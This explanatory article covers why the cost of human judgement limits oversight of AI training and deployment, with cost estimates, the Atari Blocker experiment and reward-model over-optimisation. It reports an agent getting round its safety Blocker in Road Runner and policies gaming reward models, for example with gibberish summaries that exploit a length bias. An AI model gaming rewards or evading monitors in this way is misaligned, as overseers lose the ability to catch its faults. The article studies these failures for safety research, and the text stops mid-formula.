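# The cost of human feedback as a limit on AI safety

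## Why is the cost of human judgement a safety problem?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge what an AI model produces, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they rated highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for refining large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Human judgement is slow and expensive, while a model can produce millions of answers. People therefore see only a small fraction of what a system does, in training or in use, and they would have immediately rejected some of what they don't see.

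An *output* is anything a model produces that someone could judge. It can be an answer, a single action such as deleting a file, or the whole sequence of actions an AI agent takes to carry out a task. A *human judgement*, or *label*, is one person's verdict on an output or on which of two outputs is better. Researchers call the model the *policy* because it works as a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

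In reinforcement learning, a policy produces an output, the output receives a score (the reward), and the training procedure uses that score to adjust the model's internal numbers. For language models, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), preferred answers become more probable and unfavoured ones less so. Nobody has to write out the correct answer in advance, but what the model learns depends on where the score comes from.

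For some tasks, such as arithmetic or code that comes with tests, a program can supply the judgement. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes training with these "verifiable rewards" from RLHF, which grew up around goals that are hard to specify. One of Lambert's examples is a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it; another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. Most people could say which reply they would rather get, but they couldn't write down the rule they used. RLHF relies on the fact that people usually find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to demonstrate or define it. People judge only some of the outputs, and developers train a *reward model* on those judgements to predict what people would say about the others.

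The cost of careful human judgement is a safety problem because it leads developers to substitute signals that can reward the wrong behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The developer would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has that much time for every training example, so the developer uses a quicker signal, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A signal based on visible dirt gives the same reward for sweeping a mess under the rug as for removing it, though a user who lifted the rug would object immediately. The training goes wrong even though people know what they want and can tell when they haven't got it, because checking every result properly would take too long.

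### "Cannot judge" and "cannot afford to judge"

This area of research is usually called *scalable oversight*, a term that covers two difficulties that writers often merge. The first is a limited budget for human attention, which is how Amodei and colleagues presented the problem. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, also lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation among the practical challenges behind scalable oversight. The second is supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, which is how Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined the problem in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Jan Leike raises the same concern in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. As AI advances, models take on harder tasks, but people do not become able to reliably evaluate harder ones.

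Some outputs are impossible for people to judge however much time they have, such as a plan whose danger depends on science that no human understands. A competent person could judge other outputs correctly in an afternoon, but the developer may have a thousand of them and not have time to check them.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that limited reviewing time is a more central problem than the limits of human understanding. Developers will probably need to oversee a great many actions, so they will have to set an *oversight budget*, the amount of human time available for each one. A team with 1,000 hours of reviewers' time and 100,000 outputs to cover has 36 seconds for each. How subtle a fault the team can catch depends on that time rather than on the limits of human understanding. Since no sensible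 project would use nearly all its reviewing time on a single action, reviewers will miss a wide range of faults that they could have found with more time.

Shlegeris's other reason is that he expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that are not vastly cleverer than people. He thinks it implausible that such a model could take a dangerous action that an AI project's entire staff, working on nothing else, would fail to understand. He finds it very plausible that the action would get past a reviewer with the ordinary amount of time. Readers who expect AI systems to leap far beyond human ability will give this argument less weight. Shlegeris also concedes that for sufficiently subtle actions there is no practical difference between a check that is too expensive and one that is impossible, because checking a single action would take more resources than the project has.

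In the comments under the essay, one reader asked what it would mean to understand an action, and a reply gave the example of a code change. A developer tells an AI to fix a bug. The AI writes code, runs tests in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and submits a pull request, a proposed change that awaits review before it joins the shared code. The reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it does active harm, for instance by opening a security hole. That takes some understanding of the surrounding code, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the change, and the reviewer may want to read the record of everything the AI did. The reviewer needs to judge only how good this fix is, without knowing the best possible one, and a competent programmer can do that given time.

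Software companies now face this case daily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests with AI. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%. Engineers had run short of time, and automated reviewers made up much of the shortfall. The researchers found no rise in the proportion of changes that engineers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that such measures miss many defects and incidents.

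That company was unusually enthusiastic. Results were more uneven across the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Reviewers looked at roughly 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate dropped below 30%. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep pace.

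Under this pressure, reviewers' checks can look much like the cleaning robot's visible-dirt test. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers concluded that the developers opted for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". The sample is small and mostly from one firm, but these developers are heavy users with good resources, and the researchers expect other people to have a harder time.

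The line between the two problems is less clear than their labels suggest, partly because it depends on who is judging. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied a healthcare platform that an operator with no formal software training had built using coding agents. She could not realistically read the source code, whereas a trained engineer could have read any given part and would have been deterred only by the total amount. She could test whether a page worked by trying it, but she could not see whether a backup was usable, and her automated checks failed most clearly on hidden matters like this.

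More time does not always lead people to a good verdict. Casper and colleagues classify mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, but they classify people's poor performance on difficult tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF. As evidence for that limit, they cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. The result suggests that even patient readers miss errors, but it is not decisive. People allowed unlimited time may not use it, and Casper and colleagues observe that evaluators paid per example have a motive to cut corners. They also classify as fundamental cases where people could reach the right verdict through research too extensive to be feasible, but those cases belong with the problem of cost.

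This distinction changes the situation researchers have to plan for. Shlegeris asks them to picture people who can produce a couple of labels themselves, slowly and at great expense, rather than people who can produce none. The best approach then depends heavily on *sample efficiency*, meaning how much a model improves per human judgement. If large models learn a lot from each label, a developer might do best to buy far fewer labels and spend far more on each, which would raise the oversight budget per output. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) took up this framing and compared ways of dividing a fixed sum between a few good labels and many cheap ones.

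### Too few judgements, or judgements that come too late

Even when reviewers judge well enough, the process can fall short on what Shlegeris calls *throughput* or *latency*. It falls short on throughput when the budget does not buy enough judgements of the required quality, and on latency when the judgements arrive too late to be useful.

Spending more on human review solves the problem of volume more readily than the problem of speed. If ten reviewers each need an hour to check a code change, they can check 80 changes in an eight-hour day. Ten more reviewers would raise that to 160, but every change would still wait at least an hour for a verdict. Amodei and colleagues described both problems in 2016, when they considered having a person approve the risky actions an AI system takes while exploring its surroundings. The system might need to take too many such actions for people to check,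 or take them too fast.

If people must approve potentially catastrophic actions in advance, agents sit idle while they wait and become less useful, which gives the developer a reason to relax the rule. But checking afterwards is not enough when the danger is a *high-stakes failure*, a single bad output whose harm no later correction can undo. The reply about code changes allowed for this risk by noting that a reviewer may need to read suspicious code before the AI runs it, even inside the sandbox, depending on how secure the sandbox is.

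Shlegeris notes that late labels also make *online training* less effective. In online training, developers collect new judgements on the current policy's outputs as the policy changes, so a label that takes two weeks describes an outdated policy. Delays also affect ordinary code review. A study by He and colleagues found that, after the company set its target, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval than comparable changes. This is a correlation, and the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the analysis could not capture.

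### Why developers cannot simply store judgements and reuse them

All this would matter less if developers could pay for human judgements once. In image classification they more or less can, because the correct label for a photograph doesn't depend on which model is being trained. People label a large collection of photographs, and any number of later models can learn from the same labels. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains why this doesn't work when people judge a model's own output.

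Christiano's example is a system that answers questions. The developer could collect a database of questions with answers written by people, and train the system to match those answers. This data is reusable, but it captures little of what makes an answer good. The system gets no reward for a helpful answer that is worded differently from the recorded one. Training also doesn't encourage the system to answer differently from a person when that would be more helpful, for example by using plain, formulaic language or admitting that it doesn't know something any person would know. Once real users ask follow-up questions or explain what the system just got wrong, the conversation moves away from anything in the database.

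The alternative is to have a person score the system's own answers to questions. The scores then cover what the system actually says, including its mistakes, but nothing else. There are so many possible answers that another model, asked the same questions, will give answers nobody has scored. So will the same model after further training, since training is meant to change its answers. Systems that act in the world also alter their surroundings, each in its own way, and so end up in situations the others never met. People therefore have to keep judging for as long as the training continues, and start again with the next model.

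Stored judgements still have some use. *Offline training* relies on a fixed set of them, which presumably remains a fair guide while the policy's new outputs resemble the old ones. Christiano points out that people may want to grade a system more strictly as it improves, so absolute scores need constant readjustment, whereas a model of which answer is better than which can stay in use. Developers still have to pay for new judgements, however, and Christiano sees this cost as directly relevant to safety. He thinks that training methods with more human involvement tend to make AI systems easier to control, so expensive feedback counts most heavily against the methods he would most like developers to use.

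### Four ways of coping

Hiring more staff will not close the gap alone. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that even for simple behaviours, all the human labour available would not be enough to make systems behave well robustly. Developers and researchers have four main responses.

*Amortised oversight* means collecting a limited number of human judgements and training a reward model to supply the rest, as Christiano and colleagues did in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). *AI judges* are models that assess outputs instead of people, either to provide rewards during training or to serve as a *monitor*, an automated system that inspects a deployed model's outputs and flags or blocks some of them. In *sampled oversight*, people judge only a small, usually random, share of the outputs. *Robustness*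 is a model's tendency to keep behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs without outside checks. Developers work on it so that less depends on whether anyone checks the outputs.

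## What would it take for people to judge every output?

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives the total human time needed to judge everything a model produces as C = t × N, where t is the average time a person takes over one judgement and N is the number of outputs.

If a model produces one million outputs and a person needs five minutes to judge each one, judging them all would take five million minutes, or about 83,000 hours. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so this would take about 42 person-years. At 30 seconds per output, it would take about four person-years.

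### Outputs in training

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, a model that solves problems in mathematics, coding and logic. At each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, producing 512 outputs. Over 10,400 steps, it produced about 5.3 million outputs. At five minutes per output, people would have needed about 444,000 hours, or about 222 person-years, to judge them all.

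Five minutes may be too little time to judge an output. Each one contained the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and could run to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a novella. DeepSeek later doubled that limit. A reviewer with an answer key could check the final answer in seconds, but checking the reasoning would take far longer.

Human judging would also have delayed the training. The run took 198 hours on 512 graphics processors (GPUs), according to *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!*, an online article based on the supplement to DeepSeek's paper. Fitting 444,000 hours of judging into that time would have required about 2,200 people working at all times. Extra staff could not have removed the delay entirely, because R1-Zero produced its outputs in batches of 8,192, and training on a batch could not begin until the outputs had scores. Even with a separate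 reviewer for every output in a batch, a five-minute pause for each of the 650 batches would have added 54 hours.

DeepSeek avoided this human labor by using verifiable rewards, which a program scored. The 222 person-years is the labor the run would have required if only people could judge the task.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that reliable automatic scores are hard to build for tasks such as writing. When DeepSeek trained R1, a more general assistant, it used reward models for such tasks, but only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because longer training risked teaching R1 to exploit the reward models' mistakes. If those steps kept the batch size of 512, they involved at most 205,000 outputs, which a hundred people could judge in about a month. A large company could therefore afford to have people judge every output in a short training stage, though the stage would take far longer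 than with automatic scores.

More recent runs also produce many outputs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes how one team trained an open language model, reports 4,096 to 8,192 responses for each step of reinforcement learning. At five minutes per response, one person would need 17 weeks of full-time work to judge 8,192 responses from a single step. Smaller research projects face the same difficulty. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), researchers trained a language model to use tools, and their 500-step run generated 640,000 outputs. Each output was a whole sequence of actions, and judging them all at the same rate would take 27 person-years.

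### Outputs in everyday use

A model produces far more outputs once the public is using it. In July 2025, OpenAI told the news site Axios that ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion the previous December, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. If each prompt gets one reply and each reply takes five minutes to judge, judging one day's replies would take 208 million hours, or an eight-hour day for 26 million people.

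For comparison, Mercor, a company that hires specialists to help train AI models, has more than 30,000 contractors, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). If all of them spent eight hours a day checking ChatGPT, they would have about a third of a second for each reply. Saunders and colleagues put the minimum time for any human judgement at a tenth of a second. Even at that speed, which is too fast to read a sentence, the work would occupy about 8,700 people every day.

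The current daily total is probably higher. OpenAI has not published a newer one, but ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*. In July 2025 it had 700 million, who each sent about 26 messages a week, according to a blog by the software company Panto. At that rate, a billion users would send about 3.7 billion messages a day. The rate may also have risen, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

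The table gives the person-years needed to judge every output at three different oversight budgets.

| Outputs | 30 seconds each | Five minutes each | One hour each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool-use research run (640,000) | 3 | 27 | 320 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero training (5.3 million) | 22 | 222 | 2,700 |
| One day of ChatGPT at the 2025 rate (2.5 billion) | 10,400 | 104,000 | 1.25 million |

Most chatbot replies do not need even five minutes of attention. A poor recipe, for example, does little harm. But choosing which replies to review carefully requires a judgement about every one, and there are too many for people to do this unaided.

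### What human judgement costs

The price of a judgement depends mainly on who makes it. *Scale AI Slashed Contractors as Surge AI Quietly Hit $1.4B Run Rate* (Pietro R., 2026) reports that Surge AI, a company that supplies human judgements to AI developers, pays its contractors $18 to $24 an hour. Mercor's specialists, who include doctors, lawyers and programmers, earn up to $100 an hour, according to Minfin. A five-minute judgement costs $1.50 to $2 in wages at Surge's rates and a little over $8 at Mercor's highest rate.

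The developer pays more than the worker's wage. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which is based on reporting by The Information. At that ratio, a five-minute judgement by one of Mercor's best-paid experts would cost the client about $12.50, and a million such judgements would cost about $12.5 million.

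Paying people $18 an hour to judge every output in R1-Zero's training run would have cost $8 million in wages alone. That is about 40 times the cost of renting the GPUs, which comes to about $203,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed in *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!*. The GPU figure excludes the cost of the existing model DeepSeek started from. Judging the reasoning requires people who are good at mathematics and programming, and at $100 an hour their wages would have reached $44 million.

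These sums count every judgement as usable, but in practice many are not. Lambert describes a smaller contract for preference data (judgements about which of two answers is better) as costing around $500,000, with batches delivered weekly over six weeks. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches while they and the supplier settle the instructions. Suppliers are short of qualified people, so a developer may have to book work on mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never contributes to a finished model. Even at $2 each, with none discarded, $500,000 would buy 250,000 judgements, enough for less than 5% of R1-Zero's outputs.

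Developers rarely publish how many human judgements they buy. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has come with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Guo and colleagues do give figures for the data behind R1's reward models. They trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, but another DeepSeek model had made the comparisons. They trained a second, for safety, on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Both datasets are much smaller than the 5.3 million outputs of R1-Zero's training. Meta had earlier gathered preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, which Lambert cites as an example of a developer repeatedly collecting new judgements as the model changed.

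Some estimates suggest that developers already spend more on human work than on computing. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, compared the total 2024 revenues of the main data-labelling companies with the computing cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The revenues were about 3.1 times the computing cost. However, they counted only the computing for each model's final training run, not earlier experiments or the construction of data centres.

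Human data can cost more than a final training run and still be a modest part of what a developer spends on building models. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. In the same six months, Mercor's revenue from all its customers was $614 million, about 91% of it from AI model companies, as 茄子 reports. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, estimates that developers across the industry pay outside suppliers roughly $7 billion a year for data. That is about $3.5 billion every six months, well below the $5.93 billion estimated for Anthropic alone.

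Developers could afford more human judgement than they buy, but not enough to check every output. At $18 an hour and five minutes per reply, $7 billion would pay people to check less than two days' worth of ChatGPT's replies.

Much of the money also goes to work other than judging outputs. Lambert notes that developers now pay people to write prompts and difficult tasks. In one of Zhu and Kang's examples, SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used 600 high-quality annotations. Zhu and Kang estimate that these cost $60,000, assuming $100 each, compared with $360 for computing. Paying people to write tasks is attractive because once a person has written a problem with a checkable answer, a program can score every attempt at it, so the human cost no longer rises with the number of outputs.

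### An experiment in which people checked every action

Saunders and colleagues tested complete human oversight on three Atari games to find out whether an AI agent could learn a task without a single catastrophic mistake. They defined a catastrophic action as one the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A learner driver may go too slowly, for example, but must never hit a pedestrian. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot meet this standard, because an agent generally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it.

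Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an event in each game to count as one. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. The agent could avoid all these events by changing course at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognise immediate danger but did not need to be good at the game.

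Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They slowed the game down and watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training. Whenever the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers recorded each situation, the action the agent proposed and whether the overseer blocked it.

They then used these records to train a *Blocker*, an image-recognition network that imitated the overseer's decisions. Missing a catastrophe was much worse than blocking a harmless action, so they set the Blocker to intervene even when it estimated a fairly low probability of danger. It took over from the human for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at normal speed. This is an early form of amortised oversight, but unlike a reward model, which only scores actions, the Blocker also prevented bad ones.

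With no oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a human and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the rate fell from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000. That fiftyfold improvement would be welcome where mistakes do little harm, but it would not be enough for high-stakes failures.

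The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with different designs and by one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The human judgements could be reused, unlike judgements of a chatbot's answers, because the danger looked the same whichever agent was playing.

The researchers also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. The penalties were much larger than anything the agent could gain in Pong or Road Runner, yet it never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses something it has learned as it continues to train. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability that it would choose a catastrophic action at a given moment varied between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped choosing such actions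 only when the researchers turned off both further learning and the randomness in its choices. People would therefore have had to keep checking the agent during training, even if it had behaved well for several hours.

### Why the Blocker failed in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the agent could score more points by losing a life at the right moment, because it could then replay part of the first level instead of moving on to the harder second level. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to get around the Blocker by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

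Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker probably misclassified the unusual position because it looked unlike the examples in the Blocker's training data. The agent tried actions at random, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever earned points, including any catastrophe the Blocker failed to recognise. Training therefore tended to find the Blocker's mistakes, even though the agent had no plan to deceive it.

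Errors in the human judgements also contributed. The researchers rechecked the 20,000 frames of training data, found wrong labels and spent 20 minutes correcting them. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected data cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to the final 0.0001, which suggests that accuracy can matter as much as the number of judgements. The retrained Blocker still did not prevent every death.

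### The human time needed for harder games

The three games were favourable cases because the catastrophes occurred near the start and the agents attempted them often. To estimate the human labour needed elsewhere, Saunders and colleagues expanded their equation to C = t × ρ × N_cat. N_cat is the number of catastrophe examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of frames a person must watch for each example.

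As an agent becomes safer, people need more time to find examples of its remaining failures. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds on average, the Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, and one frame in 166 contained one. Multiplying these gives about 4.4 hours of judging. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 frames. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or more than a year of full-time work.

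People also have to watch for longer when dangers appear late in a task. In the Atari exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch it. At the 0.8 seconds per frame they measured in Pong, guarding against this one type of accident would take about 22,000 hours, or 11 person-years. They concluded that their method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more varied environments.

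Several changes could reduce the time people spend overseeing an agent. Developers could use agents that seek out catastrophes early, so that people see more examples per hour, or ask people to explain why an action is dangerous when they block it. People could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar, safe territory. Breaks would require a system that recognises every new danger in time to block the action or call a person, because a single miss would defeat the purpose of the oversight.

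Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, extended the method with a learned model of the environment. Before the agent acts, their system simulates the next several steps, and a group of Blockers estimates whether they lead to a catastrophe. If the risk is too high, the system substitutes a safer action. This can prevent accidents that a last-moment correction could not, such as a crash when a vehicle is approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. In five simulated control tasks, the system caused fewer catastrophes than the methods they compared it with, including an adapted version of the original Blocker. It still has to learn what counts as a catastrophe from human judgements or from safety rules that someone has written.

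## How does a reward model stretch a few judgements over a training run?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that amortised oversight, in which a reward model supplies most of the judgements, could work with modern neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, with people judging less than 1% of what the agents did.

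One of the robots, Hopper, is a single jointed leg in a physics simulator, and the researchers wanted it to do backflips. The training had four steps:

1. The policy moves the robot, and the system records what happens.
2. A person watches two clips from the recordings, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call a tie or decline to compare the clips, in which case the system discards the pair.
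3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices by giving a numerical score to each moment of a clip.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its behaviour earns higher scores from the reward model.

The steps run at the same time, so the person soon sees clips of a more skilled robot. The researchers made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again.

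### Turning comparisons into scores

The reward model learns through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works like the Elo ratings of chess players. The gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other. In the same way, the gap between two clips' scores gives the probability that a person will prefer one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

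R_A is the sum of the reward model's scores for the moments in clip A, R_B is the same sum for clip B, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 1.5 and clip B a total of 0.5. Then exp(1.5) is 4.48 and exp(0.5) is 1.65, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 4.48 / 6.13, or 73%. The person's actual choice determines the *loss*, a measure of error that training tries to reduce. For one comparison, the loss is:

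loss = −log P(the clip the person chose)

If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chooses B, which had a predicted probability of only 27%, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training would then raise B's score relative to A's. If the totals moved to 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B, the predicted probability of B would be 55% and the loss would fall to 0.60. The full loss is the sum over all the comparisons collected so far, and a tie counts as half a choice for each clip.

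The same network scores every clip, so adjusting it after one comparison also changes the scores of similar clips that nobody has compared. A single judgement can therefore influence a large amount of training.

People make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random. The predicted probability that a person will prefer a given clip therefore never goes above 95%, which limits how far one careless answer can distort the reward model. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent absolute scores. On the robotics tasks, reward models that predicted comparisons also worked much better than ones that predicted scores.

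### What a few hours of human time achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The researchers hid the built-in scoring rules from the agents and used them to measure the results. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence task description, then compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. Each experiment with human judges took 30 minutes to five hours of their time.

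On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the standard training method did better with the contractors' judgements than with the game's own score, because the contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agent never learned to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

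Human labour no longer dominated the cost. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing, and concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion applied to judgements that an untrained person could make in a few seconds. If each judgement took an hour of expert time, labour would dominate the cost again.

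To reduce the number of labels needed, the researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked people to judge the pairs on which the models disagreed most. These pairs should have been the most informative, but on some tasks this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers called their measure of uncertainty crude. The models can disagree about a pair even when knowing the answer would do little to improve the policy, and they suggested that future methods should estimate how valuable the answer would be.

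The timing of the judgements also mattered. In one test, the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of what makes good play, and the policy exploited what it had missed. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this, because the reward model could learn from the policy's latest behaviour.

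### What goes wrong on outputs nobody judged

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those people have judged. It may give high scores to bad outputs of other kinds, and training tends to find these mistakes, as it did with the Blocker in Road Runner. *Over-optimisation* means training so hard against a reward model that its scores rise while the real quality of the outputs falls.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and used human judges to measure over-optimisation. The reward model learned from up to 64,832 human comparisons, and each main training run then produced about a million summaries. People preferred the trained models' summaries to those of a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written ones.

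However, the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. In one test, people made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit also made a summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. A policy trained on a reward model with this bias can score higher by writing longer summaries than people want.

To see how far they could safely train, Stiennon and colleagues optimised a series of policies more and more strongly against an earlier reward model. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

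The most heavily trained policy wrote summaries that any labeller would have rejected at a glance. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a flatmate's rent used much the same phrases, including "stubbornly" and "pls halp". The reward model gave these summaries high scores, and nobody checked them during training.

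### The over-optimisation curves

Measuring this effect precisely would take a great many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by replacing human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and trained policies against the smaller models. They could then check any answer's true score at almost no cost.

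They plotted the gold score against how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They measured this distance as d, the square root of the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. To calculate the divergence, one divides the probability of each output under the trained policy by its probability under the starting model, takes the logarithm, and averages the results over the trained policy's outputs. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained policy favours outputs that the starting model would rarely have produced.

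They studied reinforcement learning and a simpler method called *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The gold scores followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score. The number α describes how quickly the score rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and the training method.

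Suppose, using made-up values for best-of-n, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. Quality peaks at d = 2, where the improvement is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. This is equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 3, or the best of about 22,000 answers, the improvement is only 0.75. The larger search finds answers that get higher scores from the reward model but are worse.

Gao and colleagues devised the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They suggested that two kinds of error shape the curves. Random noise in the reward model's scores wastes some of the optimisation, which reduces α. The decline, which β describes, probably comes from outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long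 after the extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had lower values of β, so quality fell less sharply.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and the researchers warned that the curves might not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model. But the same basic shape has appeared with newer methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described these methods' results.

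The gold model also leaves out the judges' own mistakes. It is right by definition, whereas a real labeller may choose an answer that only appears good. The curves therefore measure only how well a reward model copies its judges.

### How much do more labels help?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more labels led to better gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data. Quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same ones four times made no difference. The researchers could not find a simple formula for how α and β changed with the number of labels.

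A formula from 2026 suggests that the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

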